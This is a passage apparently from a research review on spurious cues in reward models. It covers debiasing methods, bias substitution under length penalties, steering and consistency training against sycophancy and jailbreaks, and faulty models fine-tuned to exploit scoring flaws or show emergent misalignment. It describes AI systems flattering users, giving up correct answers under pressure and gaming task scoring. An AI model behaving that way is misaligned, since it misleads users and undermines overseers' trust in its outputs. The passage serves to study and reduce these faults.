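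In a third test, on formatting, Li and colleagues added false examples, about 2% of the training data, that labeled a response in bold or as a list as better than the same text without formatting. After plain training, the reward model scored bold text higher 89.0% of the time and lists higher 92.5% of the time. As an extra baseline, they deleted the false examples, which brought these rates to 49.0% and 52.5%. DIR brought them to 51.2% and 52.0%. Deletion is much simpler, but it lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points on all four parts of a standard benchmark, a surprisingly large loss for so few examples. DIR lost 5 points on one part and gained 6 to 9 on the others. Deletion is possible only when developers know which examples are false, as they did here.

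### Separating the cue without naming it

All the methods so far need someone to name the cue. CausalRM, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, does not. It splits the reward model's representation into a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512, and computes the reward from the causal part alone. Three further terms in the training objective shape the split:

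- A penalty limits how much information each part can hold.
- A decoder has to rebuild the original representation from both parts together, so that neither becomes empty.
- An adversary tries to predict the rater's choice from the non-causal part, and the training removes whatever helps it.

It is not obvious why this should remove a spurious cue. A phrase that appears mostly in preferred responses helps predict the rater's choice, so the adversary's term should push it out of the non-causal part. The decoder then favors keeping it in the causal part, where it can affect the reward. Lin and colleagues proved that the same difficulty arises for any method that uses pooled data with no information about which features are stable.

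CausalRM nevertheless did well in what Yang and colleagues describe as a sycophancy test. In the training data, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. In the test data, they added the phrase to both kinds of response with probability 0.3, so it no longer indicated which response was preferred. The table gives each method's accuracy at picking the preferred response and the difference from its accuracy when trained on clean data.

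| Method | Original datasets | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 59.2% (−11.4) | 53.9% (−5.8) |
| InfoRM | 66.8% (−4.0) | 57.3% (−2.5) |
| CausalRM | 70.6% (−1.7) | 61.2% (−1.1) |

The information limits probably account for much of this. Removing them lowered accuracy on the original datasets to 46.0%, while removing the adversary lowered it only to 67.3%. A tight limit may favor features that predict the rater's choice in many different ways over a single phrase. But accuracy below chance could also mean that training had failed.

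The planted phrase doesn't express agreement with the user, so this tests resistance to a stock opening. The test includes other datasets, which makes it somewhat harder than testing only on the kind of data used in training. The baseline was trained on the same altered data.

Yang and colleagues also trained assistants, using data without the planted phrase. On five sets of math problems from outside the training data, the assistant trained with CausalRM answered 89.6% correctly, compared with 83.1% for the one given plain reward training. In conversations from other datasets, an AI judge preferred the CausalRM assistant's responses 51.3% of the time and the other assistant's 16.1% of the time, with ties in the rest. These are gains in quality on new tasks, but Yang and colleagues did not measure how often either assistant agreed with a mistaken user.

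### Giving cue-dependent examples less weight

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, leave the representation alone and change how much each training pair counts. Before training, simple rules produce edited versions of each preferred response. The rules may remove formatting, cut repetition, or replace confident and flattering phrases with neutral ones. During training, DynaCF checks how much each edit changes the margin m, the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. The pair's weight is

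weight = max(0.1, 1 − s),

where s is the average change in the margin, plus an extra amount if an edit reverses the preference. If the original margin is 1.0 and neutral wording lowers it to 0.6, then s is 0.4 and the pair counts for 60% of its normal weight.

Updating the weights throughout training worked better than computing them once beforehand. An untrained reward model has not yet come to rely on any cue, so early weights mostly reflect noise. On RM-Bench, a test in which style and quality often conflict, a reward model based on Qwen3-4B scored 69.0% with plain training, 66.4% with weights computed once, and 73.1% with weights updated throughout. Its accuracy on the hardest pairs rose from 41.3% to 50.0% with updated weights. The larger Qwen3-8B gained less, going from 72.2% to 74.2%. Using the edited responses as additional training examples also worked less well than using them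 only to set the weights.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with plain training on the same preference data, using benchmarks that contain new examples from several domains. They did not test sycophancy or train an assistant. Their method could reduce a reward for flattering phrases, which the rules can edit, but it is less suited to reducing a reward for agreeing with a false claim. If a preferred response tells the user that 18 − 12 is indeed 5, the edits are meant to preserve that mistake as part of the content, so the margin may hardly change and the pair would keep its full weight.

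## When one cue is removed, does the model turn to another?

Most methods for debiasing reward models target one cue at a time. But raters may reward several spurious cues at once, and a reward model can still rely on the others after one is removed.

In the worked example with length added as a third cue, accuracy matches the rater's label 75% of the time, agreement 85% and length 80% (long answers tend to get "good"). The three cues are independent given the label.

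If a reward model can use accuracy, agreement and length, its best rule is a majority vote, because any two of them together are stronger evidence than the third. This rule predicts the label correctly 89.75% of the time. Accuracy decides the vote whenever agreement and length conflict. If a developer erases the spurious agreement cue, the best remaining rule follows length alone, so the model stops using accuracy, the core feature.

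The table shows how often each rule is right when conditions change.

| Change in conditions | Majority vote (before erasure) | Length alone (after erasure) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.75% | 80% |
| Agreement matches the label 10% of the time | 63.5% | 80% |
| Length matches the label 50% of the time | 80% | 50% |
| Length matches the label 10% of the time | 67% | 10% |

A developer who reversed only agreement would see an improvement from 63.5% to 80% and miss the new weakness.

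### Amplified cues in image classifiers

Trained networks behave in a similar way. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, a dataset of images in which a car is pasted onto a background with another object beside it. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the type of car 95% of the time.

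Group DRO, one of the methods tested, was given labels for one cue, for the other, or for both. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the classifier lost when a cue was misleading, compared with its accuracy on the training mix of images.

| Cue labels used | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
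| Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When only one cue was labeled, the classifier relied much less on that cue and at least twice as much on the other. Three other methods had the same problem. Across all four, the loss from the unlabeled cue was 1.2 to 3.9 times what it was after plain training. Still, labeling one cue always reduced the loss in the worst case, when both cues were misleading.

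Methods that infer the cue from an early version of the model can also target the wrong one, because networks learn different cues at different times. After one pass through the UrbanCars data, the predictions of a network trained in the standard way matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. EIIL, one of these methods, reduced reliance on the background but amplified reliance on the object when it used the network from the first pass, and did the opposite when it used the network from the second.

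The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet have a watermark in Chinese, and adding a similar watermark to test images raised a normally trained network's accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points. The watermark raised accuracy by 36 points for a network trained on images with altered textures, which should reduce reliance on texture. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so the 6-point difference amounts to three pictures.

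Li and colleagues reduced reliance on all the cues at once by training a separate final layer for each cue, on images that vary that cue, and then combining the layers' outputs. On UrbanCars, no loss in accuracy exceeded 6 points. However, the developer has to know in advance which kinds of cue to vary.

Which cue a developer removes first may also matter. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on images with informative backgrounds, watermarks or both. Classifiers trained with backgrounds did worst in new conditions, those trained with watermarks did better, and those trained with both usually fell in between. The researchers infer that removing a weak cue could increase reliance on a stronger one, although this comparison did not test removal.

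### Covering only some of the cues

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) works out when this amplification happens. Its theory is about training on edited examples, where each edit randomizes a cue without changing the correct label, for instance by swapping the background of a photograph. A cue is *covered* if the edits randomize it.

In the simplest version, the features are independent given the label, the data are unlimited and the model is linear. The influence of each feature depends on its *salience*,

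s = ln(q / (1 − q)),

where q is how often the feature matches the label in training. When the core feature points to the right label, the model is correct if

s(core) + s(uncovered cues pointing to the right label) − s(uncovered cues pointing to the wrong label) > 0,

with the saliences added up over the cues in each group.

In the worked example, the saliences are 1.10 for accuracy, 1.73 for agreement and 1.39 for length. Consider a good answer that is accurate and agrees with the user but is short, so length points to the wrong label. Without edits, the sum is 1.10 + 1.73 − 1.39 = 1.44, and the model is correct. If the edits remove agreement, it no longer compensates for the misleading length, so the sum is 1.10 − 1.39 = −0.29 and the model is wrong.

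Alavi proves that covering a cue can harm particular groups in this way but never lowers worst-group accuracy. The worst case is when every uncovered cue is misleading. In the example, covering agreement raises the sum for that case from −2.02 to −0.29, which is still too low for a correct answer.

Developers can leave some cues uncovered if the core feature's salience exceeds the combined salience of those cues. Better ratings could make it safer to remove only some of the cues. For example, if more careful raters made accuracy match the label 90% of the time, accuracy's salience would rise to 2.20, and covering agreement alone would be enough.

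Alavi tested the theory on pictures of cats and dogs with four planted cues, such as a colored patch and a border, covering the cues in every combination. Covering all four raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 70.9%. When the newly covered cue had pointed to the right label and a misleading cue remained uncovered, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. But the theory also predicted no change in groups whose misleading cues were already covered, and accuracy in these groups fell by 8.5 points. In some of those pictures, the animal's own features had apparently led the network to the wrong label, and the planted cues had corrected the error.

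The effect was milder in a test of a pretrained network on a version of Waterbirds with watermarks. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, but it raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%.

When a model uses many cues, its reliance on any one of them is also harder to detect. In a test with eight planted cues, randomizing one rarely changed the prediction, because the others outweighed it. A search for edits that changed predictions found no cues in three of five runs, whereas a search for edits that changed the model's score found all eight. Tests that change one cue and compare final decisions may therefore miss a cue the model uses.

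### When the edits are faulty

An edit can accidentally damage the core feature. For example, rewriting an answer so that it no longer agrees with the user might make it inaccurate, while its label remains "good". Developers can use an automatic check, or *validator*, to reject such edits, but it will miss some.

In Alavi's simplest model, every group stays correct as long as the share of faulty edits among the accepted ones is below

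(p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1),

where p is how often the core feature matches the label, R is the combined salience of the uncovered cues, and σ is the logistic function used earlier for reward models. Suppose accuracy matches the label 75% of the time and the only uncovered cue matches it 70% of the time. The limit is then (0.75 − 0.70) / 0.5 = 10%. At that point, the faulty edits have lowered accuracy's match rate to 70%, so it is no more useful than the uncovered cue. With every cue covered, the limit is 50%. Better coverage thus leaves more room for errors in the check.

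Models that fit their training data perfectly can be much more fragile. If the uncovered cues always match the label in training, a single faulty edit can make such a model ignore the core feature. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one faulty edit brought worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Penalizing large weights restored some tolerance for faulty edits.

The larger networks did not show such a sharp threshold, but faulty edits still greatly reduced accuracy when coverage was partial. On the bird photographs with only the background covered, a 5% share of faulty edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. On the cats and dogs with full coverage, a 30% share lowered it from 73.3% to 54.7%.

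These experiments could use exact edits because Alavi had assembled the images from separate parts. When an image generator made the edits instead, only 14% to 43% of the accepted ones changed the background to the other type, so the edits only partly covered a cue the developer had already identified. On the standard Waterbirds benchmark, worst-group accuracy was 80.0% with generated edits and 93.5% with exact ones. Refitting the last layer with cue labels reached 92.2%, so labels helped more than generated edits there.

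### Bias substitution in reward models

Reward models pose a further difficulty, because training an assistant on the reward changes the kinds of answers the reward model scores. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study what happens when developers remove one bias from a reward model before this training. They call it *bias substitution* when the assistant shifts along another spurious feature without improving in true quality.

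Their analysis describes each response by a list of measured features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, such as length and confidence. It approximates the reward R by a weighted sum of these features, with weights g₁, g₂ and so on estimated on a fixed *audit set* of prompts and responses. The standard way to remove feature i is

R′ = R − gᵢφᵢ.

On the audit set, the new reward's weight on feature i is exactly zero, and its other weights are unchanged. The new reward is therefore guaranteed to pass if developers test for the targeted bias on the same set.

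Finding out what the edit did requires comparing an assistant trained with R to one trained with R′. The outcome depends on how their answers differ in true quality and in the other spurious features.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
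| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The last column counts changes in either direction, so an edit that targeted length and also reduced sycophancy would count as a contaminated success, which seems too harsh.

### Why a fixed audit set is not enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit set can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This is true even if the score uses the true quality of every response in the set.

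An example adapted from their proof shows why. Suppose an answer's true quality is its accuracy, and the reward is length + confidence + accuracy, each scaled to have variance 1. If the features of the starting model's answers are normally distributed and the penalty for departing from that model has strength 1, training shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by −Cov(length, confidence) and average accuracy by −Cov(length, accuracy).

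| Cov(length, confidence) | Cov(length, accuracy) | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The covariances describe the starting model's answers. All four rows use the same reward model, edit and audit set, so their audit scores are identical. In the third row, the starting model's longer answers are less confident and more accurate. Rewarding length had encouraged both of these good qualities, and removing length from the reward takes away that benefit.

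This proof requires an audit set that does not come from the starting model, as is usual with public benchmarks. If developers sample the audit responses from the starting model, they can reweight those responses to estimate what training will do. The estimate is unreliable when training favors responses that the starting model rarely produces.

A companion theorem states that developers can tell the outcomes apart if they measure true quality and every listed spurious feature in both trained assistants' answers. This follows almost directly from how the outcomes are defined, so the theorem is useful mainly as a list of what to measure. True quality is the hardest item on that list, since developers use reward models where they cannot easily measure it.

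### The effects of a length penalty

Lamparth and colleagues then trained a small assistant, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a length penalty that subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They repeated the training four times at each strength. The table compares no penalty with the 8-point penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
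| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the loss. Training without the penalty left TriviaQA accuracy and stated confidence at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes.

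Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution because confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15. A penalty on length discourages hedging, which could explain why the assistant sounded more certain, but the extra confidence cannot by itself account for the wrong answers. The penalty may have been too strong, or may have removed useful reasoning along with the padding. Training with DIR, described in the previous section, also shortened an assistant's answers, but its average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose.

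The length penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy, measured by how often the assistant changed its answer under pressure from the user. A separate analysis by Lamparth and colleagues gave some reason to expect an effect. They examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt, so penalizing length could favor endorsement. But when the models had to give a simple verdict on who was at fault, the verdict had no reliable link to length.

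### Published methods under new tests

The same team re-tested two published corrections on five reward models, using each model to choose the best of several responses. One correction estimates how reward varies with length across a whole dataset and subtracts that trend. On a set of general instructions, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value.

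That figure pools responses to different prompts, but the reward model has to choose among responses to the same prompt. When responses to the same prompt were compared, the four newer reward models all favored shorter ones after the correction, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On math problems, all five models favored longer responses, and the correlation was stronger than before in the four newer ones. The quality of the chosen responses fell in some cases and rose in others. The largest reported drop in accuracy on the math problems was 3.6 points.

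The other correction, the projection that Fein and colleagues introduced, improved the chosen responses for four of the five reward models. The re-tests did not track other spurious features, so they cannot show whether the failures came from substitution or overcorrection.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. Five, including the two re-tested methods, had at least one setting where true quality fell. Twelve others reported an improvement in a trained or optimized model but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not measure true quality after optimization. None of the 30 measured confidence in the optimized model, and none had enough evidence to establish a clean success, which requires every other spurious feature to stay the same. That standard is demanding, and failing to meet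 it does not mean that substitution happened in every work.

### Tracking more features

Developers could respond by tracking more features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model with at least two starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. With such a report, developers would have seen the rise in confidence under the length penalty and could have corrected for both features together.

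Even a perfect result would establish only "no substitution within the measured panel", in the paper's words. An assistant could still have shifted toward flattery, formatting or some other habit that nobody measured. Averages can also hide changes in the measured features. If an assistant began to agree more with confident users and less with hesitant ones, its average rate of agreement might not change. The method also ignores shifts toward features that are partly relevant to quality, such as length, which matters when a question needs a thorough answer.

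Alavi's approach has the same limit. Its statistical guarantee for the trained model applies only to changes that the discovered edits can produce. In the experiment with eight planted cues, covering four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. A developer who knew about only the first four would not have thought to run that test.

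## Can an assistant be trained to ignore cues in the prompt?

A reward model affects users only through the assistant it helps to train, and a correction to the reward can go wrong during that training. Developers can skip that step by changing the assistant directly. They can edit its activations while it answers (*steering*) or train it to respond the same way with and without a cue in the prompt. Both approaches have reduced sycophancy in tests, but mostly for cues that closely resemble those the researchers had prepared for.

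### Steering attention heads

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studies models that give up a correct answer when the user objects. The user asks a factual question, then says the model's answer doesn't seem right and asks whether it is sure. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Gemma-3 4B went from a right answer to a wrong one 21% of the time and from wrong to right 11% of the time. A method that stopped the model from ever changing its answer would therefore also prevent useful corrections.

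To find where the model represents this behavior, Genadi and colleagues trained linear probes to tell dialogues in which the model gave in from dialogues in which it held firm. They probed three kinds of activation: the residual stream, which is the running vector that each layer adds to; the MLP blocks, which process each token separately; and the attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They then shifted the activations along the probe's direction w:

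h′ = h + α · s · w/‖w‖,

where s is a scaling factor and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from sycophancy. Unlike erasure, steering adds the same amount to every activation, so the concept remains readable afterward.

The table shows how often each model gave up an answer that had been correct.

| Intervention | Gemma-3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
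| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Sycophancy direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Sycophancy direction, MLP blocks | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Sycophancy direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Probe accuracy was a poor guide to where steering would work. A probe on Gemma's residual stream was 99.6% accurate, yet steering there did not help. Steering worked best on a small set of attention heads in the middle layers, which attend mainly to the user's objection and the model's apology.

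The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions. If that is right, the steered Gemma gave up 31 of 90 correct answers and the original 35 of 86, a difference that could easily be chance. The steered Llama gave up 21 of 84 and the original 44 of 85, which is much less likely to be chance. By the same estimate, the number of wrong answers that became right after the objection rose from 19 to 29 in Gemma and fell only from 20 to 18 in Llama, so steering did not simply make the models less likely to change any answer.

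The directions transferred modestly to other questions. On MMLU, the rate of giving in fell from 52.0% to 44.4% in Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% in Llama. On ARC, a set of science exam questions, it fell from 52.4% to 51.5% in Gemma and from 53.4% to 46.7% in Llama. For Llama on MMLU, the instruction to stay truthful worked slightly better than steering, with a rate of 58.3%.

Giving in to an objection may also be a different behavior from deferring to an opinion stated in the question. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured both in 13 checkpoints from five model families. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, before any training as an assistant. Giving in to objections was largely absent from base models but present in every checkpoint after that training. Most tests of the training methods described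 next measure deference to a claim in the prompt, so success on them would not show that a model keeps its answer when a user objects.

### Matching outputs or activations

*Consistency training* uses pairs of prompts that differ only in a cue. For example, both prompts might ask for 2 + 2 and offer (A) 5 and (B) 4, but in one of them the user adds that they like answer A. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of this training.

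*Output consistency*, which they call bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), first records the model's answer y to the prompt without the cue. It then trains the model to give that answer to the cued prompt, by minimizing

loss = −log P(y | prompt with cue).

If the model answers B without the cue but has a 50% chance of answering B with the cue, the loss is 0.69. Raising that chance to 90% lowers the loss to 0.11.

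*Activation consistency* (ACT) compares the activations h that the model computes for the two prompts:

loss = average of ‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(prompt without cue)‖².

Here h₀ comes from the original model and stays fixed. The average covers every layer, but only the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share. Training on all token positions made the models behave erratically.

Neither loss uses the correct answer. If the model answers that 2 + 2 is 5 when the prompt has no cue, both losses train it to keep giving that answer.

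Irpan and colleagues trained five models on reasoning and science questions in which the user preferred a wrong answer. They then tested the models on MMLU questions with the same kind of cue. The first three columns of numbers show how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer, and the last three show accuracy on MMLU without the cue.

| Model | Avoided, before | Output | Activation | MMLU, before | Output | Activation |
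|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

The two versions did about equally well on sycophancy, and the Gemma models gained 10 to 15 points with little or no loss of general accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less sycophancy to correct. Its gain from activation consistency was within the margin of error, and it lost 2.5 points on MMLU.

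The versions differed more on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In Gemini, jailbreaks succeeded about 57% of the time before training, 38.1% after training for activation consistency, and 5.7% after training for output consistency. But training for output consistency also made the model refuse more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It answered 75.5% of these, compared with 88.3% after training for activation consistency and about 94% before training.

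### Matching other components

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two more versions. *MLP consistency* matches the activations inside the MLP blocks, using cosine similarity. *Attention consistency* matches how each head divides its attention among the earlier tokens, using a distance between probability distributions.

They compared all four versions on two Gemma 3 models, two Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For multiple-choice questions, they measured how much more often a model picked a wrong answer when the prompt suggested it. Before training, Gemma 3 4B picked the suggested wrong answer 52 percentage points more often on MMLU. The table gives the fraction of this effect that remained after training, averaged over the five models. The last column shows how often the models agreed with users on questions of opinion, where 50% would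 mean no sycophancy.

| What the training matched | Held-out questions | MMLU | Agreement on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% |
| Outputs | 0.78 | 0.95 | 78% |
| Residual-stream activations | 0.04 | 0.03 | 80% |
| MLP activations | 0.19 | 0.10 | 84% |
| Attention patterns | 0.02 | 0.09 | 84% |

On multiple-choice questions, matching anything inside the network nearly eliminated the cue's effect, while matching outputs barely helped. This contradicts Irpan and colleagues, who found equal gains from both methods, even on Gemma 3 4B, which both studies tested. Tuning may explain part of the difference, because output consistency seems to depend heavily on the training setup, and Irpan and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each method.

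The opinion questions are the harder test, since the cue is no longer a suggested answer to a factual question. On these questions, the methods that had almost eliminated the effect of a suggested answer lowered agreement by only 6 to 10 points. Output consistency lowered agreement the most on average, but only because of one model, Gemma 3 27B, whose agreement fell from 92% to 46%. Agreement in the other four models fell by 1 to 5 points.

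#### Transfer between kinds of cue

Gautam and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 27B against one problem and tested it on others. Training it for output consistency on jailbreak prompts cut the effect of a suggested answer to 42% of its original size, although the model had seen no sycophancy prompts. The same training did not reduce jailbreaks, which succeeded 49% of the time before training and 51% after. When the model was instead trained against sycophancy with MLP consistency, jailbreaks still succeeded 47% of the time.

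In another test, the user rejected every answer for 20 turns. By the last turn of open-ended conversations, the untrained model's responses sounded highly distressed 62% of the time. Output consistency reduced this to zero, but the three internal versions raised it to between 85% and 90%. A long conversation full of rejections has no close counterpart without the cue, so most of the activations have no suitable target to match.

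The transfer results are uncertain. For example, the main text reports that the jailbreak rate of the model trained to stay calm under rejection rose from 49% to 87%, but an appendix gives the same two numbers as the share of harmful requests that the model *refused*. The change would be a serious side effect if the main text is right and a large improvement if the appendix is.

Training transferred more clearly between cues of the same kind. Given 32 biographical facts about a notorious person or a fictional villain, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model answered as that character 93% of the time. After output consistency training with facts about Hitler alone, it answered as none of the 44 characters tested, and training with facts about Gandhi worked just as well. But Gautam and colleagues report that no version of consistency training has solved the case where the facts come after the question.

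### When the model already misbehaves

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when that assumption fails. They created 108 faulty models by fine-tuning open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in controlled ways, then applied seven consistency methods to them.

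Only two of the seven methods, output and activation consistency, train a model to ignore a cue. The other five train a model on its own answers after it scores, filters or revises them. For example, one keeps the most confident of three answers, and another has the model improve its own draft. These five make a model more consistent with itself in a broader sense, so their results provide little evidence about cue invariance. The same is true of the paper's main theorem, which is about picking the highest-scoring of several answers.

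The table shows the average change in the rate of misbehavior, in percentage points, and the share of runs in which misbehavior fell for the two cue-invariance methods. Each entry is based on 20 runs.

| Fault | Output consistency | Activation consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −48.5 (95%) | −55.2 (100%) |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 (95%) | −17.2 (95%) |
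| Relying on a planted spurious concept | −13.2 (70%) | +9.5 (30%) |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 (35%) | +18.8 (10%) |

Both methods greatly reduced the first two faults. The spurious concept was a link between mentions of ambiance in restaurant reviews and middling ratings. One method strengthened this link and the other weakened it, but neither effect was statistically significant. Sycophancy increased under both methods, but only the increase under activation consistency was significant.

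Africa and Mani created the sycophantic models by fine-tuning on greatest common divisor problems in which the user proposed an answer and the model confirmed it. The user was always right during this fine-tuning, so agreeing was always correct, but the test used wrong proposals. Africa and Mani attribute the contrast with Irpan and colleagues' results to the starting models. Ordinary models are usually not sycophantic without the cue, whereas these models' answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic already, and consistency training reinforced the sycophancy.

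This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If the training worked perfectly, a model would behave with the cue exactly as it had without it. Sycophancy could then rise only if the model had been *more* sycophantic without the cue, or if the training had side effects. In the paper's example, the clean prompt just asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, so there is no proposed answer to agree with. Part of the rise may therefore come from side effects on models that had learned to do little but confirm answers.

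The risk also seems smaller for finished assistants. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 base models, but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the versions already trained on human feedback. Developers have more reason to worry if they apply consistency training earlier, or to a model with an undetected fault.

### Correct cues and cues in new places

Most of these tests use only cues that suggest a wrong answer. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) also tested cues that suggest the correct answer. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four methods: output consistency, activation consistency, attention consistency, and reinforcement learning to make the model pick the suggested answer equally often with and without the cue. All four methods used the same questions,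 with the cue always at the start of the prompt.

Every method reduced the influence of wrong suggestions, but also reduced the influence of correct ones about as much. On questions that a model got wrong without help, it originally followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time, and afterward it followed both far less often. Gupta and colleagues consider this a shortcoming, since a good assistant would still accept a correct suggestion.

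That standard may be too strict for their cues, which are bare statements such as "I believe the answer is B". A model that doesn't know the answer can't tell which of these statements are right, and the training is meant to make it ignore them all. The loss matters more if the model also learns to ignore users who give a good reason or know something it doesn't.

Changing the training answers to reward correct suggestions mostly weakened the whole effect. Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising result from another team, which used reinforcement learning with cues that were right half the time and rewarded only correct answers. Those models still performed well when the cue was right.

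The results depended heavily on the cue's position. When the cue came before the answer options, as in training, most methods removed much of its influence. When it came at the end of the prompt, activation and attention consistency removed less than a tenth of its influence, and output consistency made Llama follow the cue more than it had before training. Varying the cue's position during output consistency training fixed the problem at the end of the prompt, but in Llama it halved the benefit at the start. The methods also worked less well on five other kinds of cue, such as a misleading fact or a planted earlier answer, than on the trained cue.

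Some of the benefit may have little to do with consistency. Fine-tuning Gemma on its own answers without cues reduced cue-following two-thirds as much as output consistency did, but the same control made Llama follow cues more.

### Does matching activations add anything?

Matching activations constrains how the model processes the prompt, but the model can still attend to the cue while writing its response. Irpan and colleagues estimated the effect of a perfect match by copying the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B as it read the cued prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 64% after activation consistency training, and they suggest that attention to the cue during the response accounts for some of the remaining 14%. This problem could be worse in models that reason at length before answering. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, found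 in four such models that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and is not already settled by the end of the prompt.

The two approaches change a network differently. In Irpan and colleagues' experiments, output consistency moved the activations for the two prompts further apart even as the answers became more alike. Gautam and colleagues found that the three internal versions shift activations in similar directions, while output consistency shifts them in a different direction.

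However, all four methods weakened the pathway that carries a cue's influence to the answer but left it in use. Gupta and colleagues traced this pathway to a few attention heads. After each method, resetting those heads to the values they take when the cue is absent corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads. A cue in a new form or place could therefore still influence the answer through this pathway.

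Neither matching activations nor training for consistent outputs is reliably better at reducing sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues found a tie, Gautam and colleagues found a large advantage for matching activations, and Gupta and colleagues found that output consistency did better in Gemma and worse in Llama. Against jailbreaks of Gemini, using both losses gave about the same result as output consistency alone. The strongest evidence for matching activations comes from deliberate attacks. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) found that activation consistency mostly held up better than output consistency in five reasoning models when the attacker adapted to the defense. Output consistency is simpler to train, however, and also works for long conversations where activations have no clear counterpart to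 match.

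## Does blocking misaligned features during fine-tuning keep a model aligned elsewhere?

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad task can make it behave badly in many other situations, which is called *emergent misalignment*. Consistency training needs a cue that researchers can add to a prompt or leave out, and emergent misalignment has no such cue. Some researchers have therefore looked for the cause inside the model and tried to keep fine-tuning from strengthening it.

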